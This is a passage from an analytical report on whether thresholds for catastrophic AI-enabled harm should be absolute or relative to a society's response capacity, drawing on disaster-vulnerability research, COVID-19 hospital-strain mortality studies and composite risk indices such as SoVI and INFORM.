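The Haitian death toll is in doubt. The government used a figure of 230,000 for most of the first year, then raised it to 316,000 without explanation. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, some observers suspected that it wanted to sustain foreign aid pledges. A journal article had estimated 158,000 deaths. The Boston Haitian Reporter's *Report questions official Haiti quake death toll* describes a draft report for the US Agency for International Development (USAID) that gave a range of 46,000 to 85,000. Haitian authorities stood by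 their own number.

A USAID official also objected that the draft's researchers had not used a representative sample and had left out badly damaged rural areas, according to KFF Health News' *Flaws Identified In U.S. Haiti Quake Death Toll Report, USAID Official Says*. Schwartz, whose team had produced the low figure, defended it in *Earthquake in Haiti*. The team had estimated that about 258,000 people had not returned to their homes, so if the official figure of 316,000 deaths were right, nobody would have been left to live in the camps. This argument is good but inconclusive, because his estimate ranged up to 375,000 and came from the same disputed survey.

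The two death tolls differ by a factor of 88 to 600, depending on which Haitian figure is right. Vulnerability clearly mattered under any of the estimates, but nobody could use the two earthquakes to calculate how many more people an AI-enabled attack would kill in one country than in another.

### Deaths across many countries

Larger datasets reduce the influence of any one earthquake. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compared yearly deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries had as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

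Later evidence supports the finding on income more firmly than the one on democracy. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) lists dozens of studies, most of which link poverty to greater harm. Its own analysis adds data on taxation and suggests that countries with larger public sectors are better at preventing harm from extreme events. But it links democracy to more recorded disasters and shows no significant effect of corruption on how often disasters occur.

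The same paper points out a problem with EM-DAT, the disaster database that many of these researchers use. It leaves out events that did little harm, so a country that protects its people well drops out of the records. As an invented example, suppose equally strong storms hit ten rich towns and ten poor ones. Sea walls fully protect eight of the rich towns, and the other two lose 10 people each. The poor towns lose 20 each. The poor towns lose ten times as many people per storm, but they look only twice as vulnerable in the database because it omits the eight storms that did no harm.

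Some researchers divide deaths by the number of people exposed. Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, did this for seven weather-related hazards, using 16,412 events that the insurer Munich Re recorded between 1980 and 2016. They counted the people within a radius of 50 to 400 km of each event. For river and coastal floods, they counted only those of them who were on flood plains.

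They found that the average death rate among exposed people fell by a factor of about 6.5 between the 1980s and 2007–2016. It fell faster in poorer countries, but in 2007–2016 it was still 4.4 times as high there as in richer ones. That ratio ranged from 1.5 for general floods to nine for coastal floods and windstorms.

This method doesn't account for the strength of each hazard, so a decade of milder storms would look like a fall in vulnerability. *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk* (Teber, Sippel and colleagues, 2026) deals with that problem more directly. It covers 7,061 disasters in 154 countries from 1990 to 2020 and scores each affected region, not just each country, on an index of health, education and income.

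People exposed to a storm in the least developed regions were 8.2 times as likely to die as those in the most developed ones (95% confidence interval about 2 to 23). For floods, they were three times as likely. The gap between richer and poorer regions persisted among floods and storms of similar intensity. Weaker weather was also enough to cause a recorded disaster in poorer regions. Measuring development by region rather than by country matters because about one disaster in seven struck a region whose level of development differed from its country's.

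Even so, the risk of dying doesn't always fall as development rises. For storms, the risk was more than twice as high in the most developed regions as in those one step below. For heatwaves, it was nine times as high in the most developed regions as in the least developed. Teber and colleagues suggest that the heatwave result may reflect older populations, or that poorer countries record few of their heat deaths. They conclude that resilience to one hazard doesn't guarantee resilience to another.

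There is some evidence that societies can reduce their vulnerability over time. *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths*, from UChicago News, reports B. B. Cael's estimate that lower vulnerability to floods and storms has saved about 350,000 lives in Asia since the late 1980s, 40% fewer deaths than if vulnerability had stayed the same. In Africa, deadly floods and storms became more frequent, mainly because more people moved into or were born in flood-prone areas. Better emergency care alone would not reverse this increase in exposure.

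Identifying which policies helped is harder. UNDRR's *Annual Report 2025* states that disaster mortality is six times lower in countries with comprehensive early warning systems. But those countries also tend to have stronger governments, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the warnings.

All of this research measures harm in deaths, people affected or money, and uses social conditions to explain it. It therefore supports considering a society's capacity to respond when estimating harm. A developer who assumes that an attack would kill the same share of people everywhere could produce an estimate several times too high or too low. But the research doesn't establish that harm should count as catastrophic only when it exceeds that capacity.

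### Objections to the idea of vulnerability

The historian Greg Bankoff argued in "Rendering the World Unsafe" (2001) that "vulnerability" continues an old Western habit of describing much of the world as dangerous and in need of rescue. In colonial times, Europeans called these regions tropical and diseased, and offered Western medicine. After 1945, Western governments called them underdeveloped and offered aid and investment. Now experts call them vulnerable and offer technical help. Bankoff argued that each label hides the differences between these societies and makes outside help seem necessary.

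Defenders can reply that the Pressure and Release model traces vulnerability partly to colonial rule and foreign debt, so it doesn't portray the West simply as a rescuer. The gaps in death rates are also real. But Bankoff's warning still applies when a company in California uses a single score to decide which countries could cope with its product. A general label can be very misleading, since Europe's 2003 heatwave killed about 68,000 people, mostly in countries that few people would call vulnerable.

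Another criticism is that lists of weaknesses leave out what people can do for themselves. In *Rising from the Ashes* (1989), Mary Anderson and Peter Woodrow urged aid workers to assess local capacities alongside vulnerabilities. In Port-au-Prince, neighbours with hand tools began digging people out long before foreign rescue teams arrived. A poor district may have weak houses and strong networks of mutual help, so a low score for housing doesn't imply a low score for mutual help. The 2004 edition of *At Risk* gave more attention to such capacities.

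Explanations based on vulnerability can also be circular. If researchers infer Country B's vulnerability from its 4,550 deaths, they can't then use that vulnerability to explain the deaths. Formetta and Feyen define vulnerability by the death rate and state their assumption that rates are higher in more vulnerable places. Teber and colleagues call such rates imperfect proxies for vulnerability because the rates also reflect the strength of the hazard.

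To avoid circular reasoning, researchers can measure conditions before the event and then check whether they predict the losses. Kahn uses income and Teber and colleagues use development scores, and researchers have also built numerical indices for this purpose. But neither income nor development measures vulnerability itself. Teber and colleagues warn that their score leaves out the quality of government and local infrastructure. Disasters also make places poorer, which may explain part of the link between poverty and deaths.

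The most serious objection for AI is that pointing to vulnerability can shift blame away from a company that made the hazard. Nobody is responsible for an earthquake, so in that case pointing to vulnerability directs attention to people who could have prevented the deaths, such as officials who ignored unsafe building. PreventionWeb's *Why "natural" disasters aren't all that natural* argues that blaming nature lets them escape responsibility for failures of development. In Bhopal, India, by contrast, a company made the hazard. Gas from its pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984, many of them in poor settlements beside the plant. Their poverty and the plant's location help explain the number of deaths, but they don't excuse the leak.

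Supporters of the Pressure and Release model would answer that it leads analysts to blame those with power, not the victims. That is true if they follow the chain back to its root causes. An analyst who stops at unsafe conditions may conclude only that a hospital should have updated its software, without asking who set its budget or who supplied the attackers' tools.

### From local disasters to global catastrophe

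Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, extended this approach to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. They thought that researchers in the field had concentrated too much on spectacular hazards, such as asteroids, nuclear war and superintelligent AI. A society can also collapse slowly, or because a modest shock hits it where it is weak. Their formula adds exposure:

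existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Vulnerabilities differ in how people come to have them. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Others result from omission, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids, or from negligence, such as security flaws in computer chips used worldwide. People keep some vulnerabilities on purpose, as when intelligence services leave software flaws unrepaired to exploit them against rivals.

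Liu and colleagues considered AI dangers that don't require a superintelligent system. AI surveillance might help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a dictator repress people, or expose hidden nuclear forces. AI-driven unemployment, cyberattacks and propaganda might damage trust so badly that governments could no longer cooperate against other threats, in which case AI would have reduced the world's capacity to respond without killing anyone.

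They also warned that a simple technical fix, such as funding AI safety research, could give policymakers an excuse to ignore harder institutional problems.

The formula supports taking capacity into account, since a modest hazard could do enormous harm to a fragile society. But it only organises ideas, and none of its three terms has a unit. Liu and colleagues also classify AI confusingly. They list misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, as an intended vulnerability, but developers don't usually intend powerful AI to be misaligned, and elsewhere the same work treats AI as a hazard. The classification affects policy, because regulators would focus on AI's makers if it is a hazard and on the people at risk if it is a vulnerability.

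Liu and colleagues accept that vulnerability hardly matters for the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. An AI system that could defeat any human defence would belong in this group, so more hospital beds or faster software patches would make little difference.

### Where AI differs from an earthquake

Disaster researchers can do little about the hazard, so they have a practical reason to concentrate on vulnerability. Teber and colleagues recommend reducing vulnerability partly because climate hazards will persist for decades and moving whole communities is impractical. AI developers can change the hazard because they decide what to train, whom to give access to it and which requests to block. In the simple formula, halving the hazard reduces risk as much as halving vulnerability. Restricting a model may take a company a day,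 while training enough security staff may take a government ten years.

The difference shrinks once a developer releases a model's weights, because nobody can reliably recall them. Society then has to live with the model much as it lives with storms, so reducing vulnerability becomes more important.

AI hazards also adapt. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker looks for the weakest targets, and an AI system can do the searching. Suppose that 10 of a country's 100 hospitals have a serious security flaw, and that a hazard strikes five hospitals. If it strikes at random, it will hit an average of 0.5 flawed hospitals. An attacker who can find the flaws will hit five. If the government then repairs five of the ten, the expected damage from the random hazard halves, but the attacker can still hit five flawed hospitals. Multiplying a hazard by a country's average vulnerability would therefore badly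 underestimate the harm from a targeted attack.

Past disasters may be a poor guide to which countries are most vulnerable to AI. Wealth generally protects people from storms, but hospitals in wealthy countries also depend more on computers. A clinic that keeps paper records may be more easily overwhelmed by patients, but it may also be harder to shut down with malware. Since the country with more computers to attack may also have more specialists to repair them, income alone isn't enough to predict which country would suffer more.

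Finally, a few identifiable firms control much of the hazard at its source, although criminals choose the targets and other developers may offer similar models. A firm that knows hospitals are badly protected can still take this into account before it releases a model. The hospitals' poor protection increases the expected harm, and it already existed when the firm chose to release the model.

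## How harm changes when capacity is exceeded

How much poor protection raises the harm from an attack depends on what happens as beds, staff and time run out. A capacity-relative rule is easiest to defend if harm suddenly gets worse once demand exceeds capacity. Hospital records from the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that death rates start to rise before that point and mostly increase gradually.

### A model with two death rates

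The simplest model divides the people who need treatment into those who get it and those who don't. Call the number who need treatment D (demand) and the number that hospitals can treat C (response capacity). If a is the death rate among treated patients and b the death rate among untreated ones, then

deaths = a × min(D, C) + b × max(D − C, 0)

The first part covers the treated patients, whose number can't exceed either D or C. The second part covers the untreated patients, and is zero when there are enough beds.

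The opening example used this calculation with death rates of 5% and 50%. The cases below use 5% and 40%, which are also invented. In these cases, the absolute threshold is 50 deaths and the capacity-relative threshold is C patients.

| Place | D | C | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated | Total | Absolute rule | Capacity-relative rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
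| Under-equipped city | 800 | 500 | 25 | 120 | 145 | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Well-equipped city | 800 | 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 40 | Not catastrophic | Not catastrophic |
| Large region | 2,000 | 2,500 | 100 | 0 | 100 | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic |
| Small island | 60 | 20 | 1 | 16 | 17 | Not catastrophic | Catastrophic |

The rules lead to the same conclusion about the two cities but to different conclusions about the region and the island. In the region, all 100 victims died despite treatment, so more hospital beds would not have saved any of them. On the island, 40 people went untreated for lack of room, and treating them would have prevented 14 of the 17 deaths (0.35 × 40 = 14).

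The number of hospital beds in a place determines which threshold it crosses first. If 5% of treated patients die, hospitals reach the absolute threshold of 50 deaths after treating 1,000 patients, so a place runs out of beds before that point only if it has fewer than 1,000 beds. The island would need about 143 patients, seven times its capacity, to cross the absolute threshold. The region would cross it with 1,000 patients and 60% of its beds empty.

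Even in this model, an event just over the capacity threshold is barely worse than one just under it. Each extra patient adds 0.05 expected deaths while beds remain and 0.4 after they run out, so harm starts to grow eight times as fast, but the total doesn't jump. If the well-equipped city had 1,001 patients instead of 1,000, expected deaths would rise only from 50 to 50.4.

### Deaths in strained hospitals

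The pandemic filled hospitals at different times and to different degrees, so researchers could compare patients treated under more and less strain. Kadri, Sun and Lawandi (2021), in *Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals*, studied 144,116 patients admitted between March and August 2020. They ranked each hospital in each month by a surge index, which compares the number and severity of its COVID-19 patients with the beds it had before the pandemic. McAlister, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions*, later used the same index in Canada and give its formula:

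surge index = 10 × (ward patients + 2 × patients in intensive care or on mask ventilation + 5 × patients on mechanical ventilators) ÷ beds

For example, a hospital with 200 beds that admits 40, 10 and 6 such patients in a month scores 10 × (40 + 20 + 30) ÷ 200 = 4.5.

Kadri and colleagues estimated that strain may have accounted for 5,868 deaths (95% confidence interval 3,584 to 8,171), or nearly one in four. *Association Between Hospital Type and Resilience During COVID-19 Caseload Stress* (Neupane, Warner and colleagues, 2024) covered 223,380 patients in 620 American hospitals from July to November 2021, when doctors had more experience and better treatments. The researchers still attributed about one in five deaths to strain, and found no significant difference between small hospitals and the most advanced centres.

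Bravata, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates*, followed 8,516 patients in 88 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They measured strain as "load", the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care divided by the number of intensive-care beds before the pandemic, and as "demand", the same number of patients divided by the highest number that hospital had at any time. A hospital with 60 intensive-care beds that peaks at 20 such patients has a load of 33% and a demand of 100% at that peak. Intensive-care patients treated when demand was above 75% died at 1.94 times the rate of those treated when it was 25% or less.

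Neither measure quite matches C in the model. Load leaves out patients with other illnesses, so a unit could be full at a load of 50%. It also doesn't count added beds, so a unit could still have room at 100%. Demand isn't based on the number of beds. Bravata and colleagues consider a fixed bed count a relatively poor measure of capacity, because hospitals opened extra beds and the number they could use depended on staff.

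Two national studies outside the United States also linked fuller hospitals to more deaths. *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk* (Wilde, Mellan and colleagues, 2021) covered 7,133 intensive-care patients in England. *COVID-19-specific Prefectural Hospital Bed Utilization Rate* (Kimura, Hosozawa and colleagues, 2025) covered 58,175 hospital patients in Japan. The table gives the risk of death relative to each study's baseline, adjusted for age, other illnesses and similar factors.

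| Study | Measure of strain | Baseline | Relative risk of death at other levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kadri and colleagues | Surge index | Lower half of hospital-months | 1.11 (50th–75th percentile), 1.24 (75th–90th), 1.42 (90th–95th), 1.59 (95th–99th), 2.00 (above 99th) |
| Bravata and colleagues | Intensive-care load | Up to 25% | 1.10 (25–50%), 1.15 (50–75%), 1.67 (75–100%), 2.35 (above 100%) |
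| Wilde and colleagues | Ventilator beds in use | 45–85% | 0.83 (below 45%), 1.23 (above 85%) |
| Kimura and colleagues | COVID-19 beds in use in the prefecture | Below 25% | 1.35 (25–50%), 1.89 (50–75%), 2.16 (75% or more) |

Most of these figures are odds ratios, and doubling the odds of death doesn't quite double the chance of dying. For example, it would raise a 15% chance to 26%. The figures for load are hazard ratios, which compare death rates over time. The highest one, 2.35, is based on only 35 patients, and its confidence interval runs from 1.25 to 4.39.

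These studies are observational, so something other than strain could explain part of the pattern. For example, full hospitals may admit only the sickest people. In Japan, the average patient was 51 years old when bed use was lowest and 63 when it was highest, and adjusting for such differences cut the top odds ratio from 3.10 to 2.16. Adjusting for severity on admission lowered it further, but 77% of patients had no recorded severity score. In the American veterans' hospitals, every patient treated at a load above 100% tested positive in March or April 2020, before doctors had learned much about the disease. The analysis adjusted for the month, but with so few patients this can't fully separate the effect of strain from that of inexperience.

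Two findings make strain a more likely cause. Wilde and colleagues had no severity scores, but a national audit found no significant change over the period in how sick intensive-care patients were on admission. *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates* followed 7,388 patients in a well-resourced American health system and found that the odds of death rose 2.6-fold in the winter surge of 2020, then returned to their earlier level. Steadily improving treatment would not produce this rise and fall.

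Changes in which patients hospitals admit can also hide harm. McAlister and colleagues found that patients in Canada with heart failure, strokes and three other common conditions were no more likely to die when COVID-19 cases surged. But hospitals admitted younger patients with fewer other illnesses during those surges, and the study couldn't show what happened to people who stayed at home. *Strain on Scarce Intensive Care Beds Drives Reduced Patient Volumes* reports modestly higher mortality among intensive-care patients without COVID-19, even though they had fewer other illnesses than patients before the pandemic, which suggests that the true effect was larger than the reported one.

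### Sharp break or gradual decline

Anderegg, Panczak and colleagues (2022), in *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland*, fitted a flexible curve relating survival to intensive-care occupancy for 18,952 patients in the country's second wave. Estimated survival after 40 days was about 81% whether 50% or 70% of the country's intensive-care beds were in use, then fell to 78.2% at 80% occupancy. The researchers estimated that keeping occupancy at 70% would have prevented 137 deaths, with a range of 27 to 242.

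This is the best evidence for a threshold, but the bend comes when nearly a third of the beds are still empty. That share depends partly on which beds are counted, because the total includes extra beds opened for the pandemic, and 70% of all available beds equalled about 85% of the certified ones. The researchers also used a smooth curve, which could show a bend but not a sudden break. National occupancy never rose above 78.8%, so the study can't show what happens when the beds run out.

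Wilde and colleagues found no threshold in England. In their model, the odds of death rose steadily, by 59% from an empty unit to a full one. The later American data on the surge index look similar. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *COVID-19 caseload stress associated with increased mortality across U.S. hospitals*, deaths increased step by step, with no level of strain above which they rose drastically.

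French, Hulse and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found a much steeper curve. Their model, built for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, predicts 12,000 excess deaths nationwide in the two weeks after intensive-care use reaches 75%, and 80,000 after it exceeds 100%. But their type of regression normally multiplies deaths by the same factor for each extra point of occupancy, so the curve would steepen even if the true relationship were closer to a straight line. Intensive-care use also rises when more people are infected, and many of them would die even with a bed. The researchers call intensive-care use a marker of wider problems, not a direct cause of the deaths.

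Overall, the evidence favours a gradual rise in the death rate among treated patients, starting while beds are still free. This contradicts the model's assumption that the rate stays the same until every bed is full. The most likely reason for the rise is that there are fewer staff for each bed, or that the staff are more tired or less specialised.

The studies provide much less evidence on b, the death rate among people who get no treatment. Bravata and colleagues had no evidence that anyone who needed intensive care was refused it, and British authorities denied that hospitals had introduced special rationing. The twofold increases in the table therefore apply to patients who were treated in strained hospitals. The model's eightfold gap between a and b could still be realistic for victims of a chemical attack who never reach a hospital.

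To see how this affects the two rules, now suppose that the death rate among treated patients is 5% when hospitals are half full and rises steadily to 10% when they are full, roughly the doubling found in the most strained American hospitals. The well-equipped city uses 80% of its capacity, so its death rate is 8% and 64 people die instead of 40. The city is now over the absolute threshold of 50 deaths but still under the capacity-relative one, because everyone got a bed.

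Supporters of a capacity-relative rule could respond by setting C at a safe level of occupancy instead of the number of beds, but the result would depend on the level they chose. At 85%, the limit that Britain's Royal College of Emergency Medicine recommends, the city can safely treat 850 patients and has not exceeded its capacity. At 70%, where survival among Swiss patients began to fall, it can safely treat only 700 and has exceeded its capacity. If harm rises gradually, someone has to choose how much extra risk is too much, just as legislators have to choose a number of deaths.

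### What the model leaves out

In the model, C is a fixed number of people, but beds free up sooner when patients have shorter stays. McAlister and colleagues report that COVID-19 patients stayed an average of 11.9 days in Alberta and 15.4 in Ontario. With eight new admissions a day, patients would occupy about 95 beds in Alberta and 123 in Ontario, so 100 beds would be enough only in Alberta. Stays also lengthened as caseloads rose, which reduces capacity when more people need it.

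The speed of an outbreak matters for the same reason. *Assessing the hospital surge capacity of the Kenyan health system* compares the same number of infections spread over 6, 12 and 18 months, and the shortest outbreak has the highest peak. It also defines surge capacity as the capacity that ordinary patients don't use, so counting every bed in Kenya would overestimate C.

The model also leaves out help from elsewhere. During England's first wave of COVID-19, hospitals increased the number of beds suitable for ventilation by 53%, and no more than 62% of these beds were ever in use nationally, according to *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England*. Yet 23 hospital trusts (groups of hospitals run as one organisation) filled all their ventilation beds on at least one day. A national total can hide local shortages unless patients can move. Suppose the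 under-equipped city has a neighbour with 500 beds and 100 patients. Without transfers, the original model gives 150 deaths across both places. If they share their beds perfectly, all 900 patients get treatment and 45 die. Real transfers take ambulances, staff and time. Britain moved more than 1,000 critically ill patients for lack of capacity during its second wave.

An event can also reduce capacity. Staff absence in English hospitals rose to three times its usual 4% at the peak of the first wave, and Japanese hospitals lost staff to quarantine. If the well-equipped city's 800 patients were in hospital for ordinary reasons, a cyberattack that closed 400 of its 1,000 beds would cause 70 more deaths without adding any patients. Deaths would rise from 40 to 110, with 30 among the 600 patients who still had beds and 80 among the 200 who did not.

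Finally, failures spread to people whom the original event never touched. *Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality* reports that the odds of dying after surgery rose 38% more in American hospitals with very high numbers of COVID-19 patients than in those with few. The increase affected urgent and emergency operations but not planned ones. The economic effects of such cascades may be far larger than the direct damage. UNDRR's *Global Assessment Report (GAR) 2025* (2025) puts the direct cost of disasters at $180–200 billion a year and the total, including cascading effects and damage to ecosystems, at more than $2.3 trillion. The larger figure combines very different kinds of loss, so it shows only roughly how much the direct cost leaves out.

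### Measuring unequal recovery without a cut-off

Harm also continues after the hospitals have emptied. After Ethiopia's famine of 1984–85, most households with few assets needed a decade to rebuild their herds. Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues (2017), in *Unbreakable*, a World Bank report, developed a measure that takes account of how well people can recover but needs no point at which capacity runs out. They define

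socioeconomic resilience = asset losses ÷ well-being losses

Asset losses are the cost of repairing or replacing what a disaster destroyed. To turn them into well-being losses, the researchers estimate how much income people lose, then how far they must cut their consumption after drawing on savings, money from relatives and government support. A dollar of lost consumption counts for more when a poor person loses it. The researchers express the total well-being loss as the drop in national consumption that, if shared evenly across the population, would reduce well-being by the same amount.

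Across 117 countries, $327 billion in yearly asset losses led to well-being losses of about $520 billion. Average resilience, the ratio of asset losses to well-being losses, was 62%. It was 81% in Denmark and 25% in Guatemala, where each dollar of damage therefore did as much harm as a $4 fall in national consumption. The poorest fifth of people in each country suffered 11% of the asset losses but 47% of the well-being losses.

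Measuring harm by well-being instead of asset losses can reverse a decision about whom to protect. Hallegatte and colleagues compared two ways of reducing the number of people exposed to disasters by 5%. Protecting only people in the poorest fifth would prevent $7 billion in asset losses a year, while protecting only people outside that group would prevent $19 billion. But the well-being gains would be $40 billion for the poorest fifth and $22 billion for the others.

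*Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues, 2025), a newer World Bank study of 132 countries, links greater resilience to wider social protection rather than to higher income itself. Middelanis and colleagues found that, on average, each dollar of asset losses did as much harm as a $2 fall in consumption. The earlier study used different methods, so the higher figure here doesn't mean that resilience declined.

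A legislator could combine this measure with a fixed threshold. If the threshold were $1 billion in well-being losses, $250 million in damage would cross it in Guatemala, compared with $810 million in Denmark. This would still be an absolute rule, but the harm estimate would account for people's ability to recover. Regulators would not have to decide when a society has been overwhelmed, and harm would count for more in places that recover slowly.

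But the measure leaves out deaths, injuries and political instability, so it could replace only the dollar half of a threshold. The estimates also come from floods, storms, earthquakes and tsunamis, whereas a cyberattack on banks might cut people off from the savings and government payments that normally help them recover. Because the researchers compare rich and poor people only within each country, a dollar of losses shared among all Danes counts the same as a dollar of losses shared among all Guatemalans, who have less to spare.

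## Indices of vulnerability and capacity, and how well they predict

To take a country's capacity into account, a developer or regulator needs a measure of it. Researchers usually measure capacity with a composite index, which combines several indicators, such as doctors per person and adult literacy, into one score. On average, disasters kill far more people in places that score badly. But a place's score can depend heavily on how the index was built, and researchers dispute how well the best-known index of epidemic readiness predicted outcomes in the COVID-19 pandemic.

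### From indicators to a single score

Nobody can observe vulnerability or capacity directly, so researchers start by choosing indicators that should be related to them and that most countries report. The choice of indicators affects whose risks an index measures. In 2025, Kumar, Chhipa and colleagues recalibrated the INFORM Risk Index, a widely used measure of the risk of humanitarian crises, because the original may have missed the vulnerabilities of women and children.

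The researchers then put every indicator on a common scale. If a high value means more risk, the usual formula for a scale from 0 to 10 is

score = 10 × (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

For hospital beds, where a low value means more risk, the researchers subtract the result from 10. Suppose a country has 2 beds per 1,000 people and the scale runs from 0 to 8. Its score for lack of beds is 10 − 10 × 2/8 = 7.5. If they decide that values above 4 are outliers and end the scale there, the score falls to 5, although the number of beds hasn't changed.

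When a country lacks data for an indicator, INFORM averages the indicators it has, which amounts to assuming that the missing one equals their average. Luxembourg reports no adult literacy rate, so this method implicitly gives it a rate of 95%, the same as Malaysia's (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024, *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*).

The next step is to weight the indicators. Giving them all the same weight is also a choice, because an index with three indicators of poverty and one of hospital beds is three-quarters about poverty. This kind of overweighting can be harder to see when one index contains others. INFORM, for example, includes both the Human Development Index and the Multidimensional Poverty Index, which overlap on health and education.

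Finally, the researchers combine the scores, usually with an arithmetic average (add the scores and divide by how many there are) or a geometric one (multiply the n scores and take the nth root). The choice of average can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, a higher score means more risk.

| Country | Hazard | Vulnerability | Lack of coping capacity | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
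| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 9 | 8 | 1 | (9 + 8 + 1) ÷ 3 = 6.0 | ∛(9 × 8 × 1) ≈ 4.2 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 5 | (5 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3 = 5.0 | ∛(5 × 5 × 5) = 5.0 |

Country E is riskier by the arithmetic average and safer by the geometric one, because a single very low score pulls a geometric average down sharply. The geometric average describes E better if its emergency services could deal with most of the damage from a severe hazard, but it greatly understates E's risk if the hazard would destroy those services too, as Hurricane Hugo did on St. Croix.

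### The Social Vulnerability Index

In 2003, the geographers Susan Cutter, Bryan Boruff and Lynn Shirley published the Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) for American counties. They gathered 42 variables for 3,141 counties, on subjects such as income, age, race, housing and employment. They then used a form of factor analysis to group variables that rise and fall together, rather than choosing the groups in advance. For example, counties with high incomes also tend to have expensive houses, so one "wealth" factor can represent both.

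Eleven factors captured 76.4% of the variation among the counties. Cutter and her colleagues set the direction of each factor so that a higher value meant more vulnerability, which for wealth meant reversing the sign. They then added the factors together:

SoVI = factor 1 + factor 2 + … + factor 11

The three geographers weighted all eleven equally because they saw no sound basis for weighting them differently. A later version of the index uses 29 variables.

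The score has no fixed zero, because each variable measures how far a county is from the average of the counties in the calculation. A county can therefore look vulnerable within a rich state and safe within the whole country. That is reasonable for a relative score. A more serious problem, which Seth Spielman and colleagues found in 2020, is that the factors also change with the set of counties, so the same data can give the same place strikingly different results.

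Spielman and colleagues also found that SoVI often contradicted the theory behind it. Higher unemployment should make a community more vulnerable, for example, but it often lowered the community's vulnerability score. This can happen because each factor in the index combines many variables, and researchers must treat the whole factor as either raising or lowering vulnerability. They advised against using SoVI to make policy.

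Other index designs have weak points too. In 2012, Eric Tate compared three common designs by recalculating each index many times with reasonable alternatives to the choices made in building it. Indices that combine a few indicators chosen from theory were most sensitive to how researchers transformed the raw data, for example into percentages or densities. Indices that group indicators into several levels, as INFORM does, were most sensitive to the weights. Statistical indices such as SoVI were most sensitive to which indicators were included and the size of the areas compared.

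### The INFORM Risk Index

INFORM's purpose is unusually close to a capacity-relative rule. Its *Results and data* states that the index identifies countries at risk of crises that "could overwhelm national response capacity". UN agencies, aid donors and the European Commission support the index, and the UN Development Programme has coordinated the INFORM partnership since January 2026, according to INFORM.

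The index has three dimensions, each scored from 0 to 10. INFORM's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

risk = (hazard and exposure)^⅓ × (vulnerability)^⅓ × (lack of coping capacity)^⅓

This is a geometric average, so if any dimension were zero, the risk would be zero. A cyclone, for example, can't cause a crisis where nobody lives.

Haiti shows how the scores build up. INFORM (2018) published these figures in its profile of the country:

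| Dimension | Categories within it | Dimension score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard and exposure | Natural 5.6; human 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Vulnerability | Socio-economic 6.6; vulnerable groups 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Lack of coping capacity | Institutional 7.6; infrastructure 7.2 | 7.4 |

The infrastructure score is the arithmetic average of communication (7.2), physical infrastructure (6.1) and access to health care (8.3). The institutional score averages disaster risk reduction (6.7) and governance (8.5).

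To combine the categories into dimensions, INFORM reverses the scores, takes their geometric average and reverses the result. As Lagüera González and Smallenbroek explain, this gives more influence to the worse score. They also describe a constant of 1 that INFORM adds to avoid zeros. For Haiti's vulnerability, the calculation is roughly

11 − √((11 − 6.6) × (11 − 4.9)) = 11 − √(4.4 × 6.1) ≈ 5.8

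An ordinary geometric average would give 5.7. The difference is small here because the two scores are fairly close.

The last step uses an ordinary geometric average:

∛(5.7 × 5.8 × 7.4) ≈ 6.3

That placed Haiti 14th in the world in 2018. Its score had risen to 7.2 by the 2024 edition (INFORM, 2024), but part of the rise may be due to changes INFORM made to its natural hazard data between the two editions.

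Halving Haiti's 2018 score for lack of coping capacity, from 7.4 to 3.7, would have lowered its overall score from 6.3 to about 5.0. Neither overall score measures how many injured people Haitian hospitals could treat. INFORM also uses the same coping score for every hazard, so the 7.4 applies to both earthquakes and epidemics, even though an earthquake calls for surgeons and heavy machinery and an epidemic calls for vaccines and isolation wards. None of the indicators measures how quickly a hospital can restore its computers.

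#### The 2024 audit

Lagüera González and Smallenbroek tested how much the scores depend on INFORM's choices. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the index's scientific lead, so this was not an outside audit. They calculated the index 5,000 times, changing the weights by up to a quarter in either direction, filling in missing data in different ways and adding a smaller constant before averaging.

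The results were fairly stable. Seventeen of the 191 countries fell most often into a risk class other than their official one. Only nine had scores that varied by more than a point across the middle 90% of the calculations. Ukraine, one of the nine, had an official score of 5.1 and a range of 4.7 to 6.0.

This is good evidence that small changes wouldn't greatly alter the index, but the audit didn't vary the largest choices. The only alternative method of averaging it tried was the smaller constant, so it didn't test the kind of reversal that affects Countries E and F. It also assumed that the data contained no errors. Some of the oldest data are governments' scores of their own progress under the Hyogo Framework, the UN's disaster plan for 2005–2015.

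The audit found that natural hazards have surprisingly little influence on the final ranking. A country's scores for drought or cyclones correlate only weakly with its overall score, mainly because different hazards rarely occur together. Landlocked countries have no coastal floods, and few countries face both severe droughts and cyclones. The indicators of vulnerability and coping capacity correlate with the overall score much more strongly. Readers who mainly want to know about a country's hospitals and government may not mind this, but the scores for those would be more useful to them than the total.

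### The WorldRiskIndex

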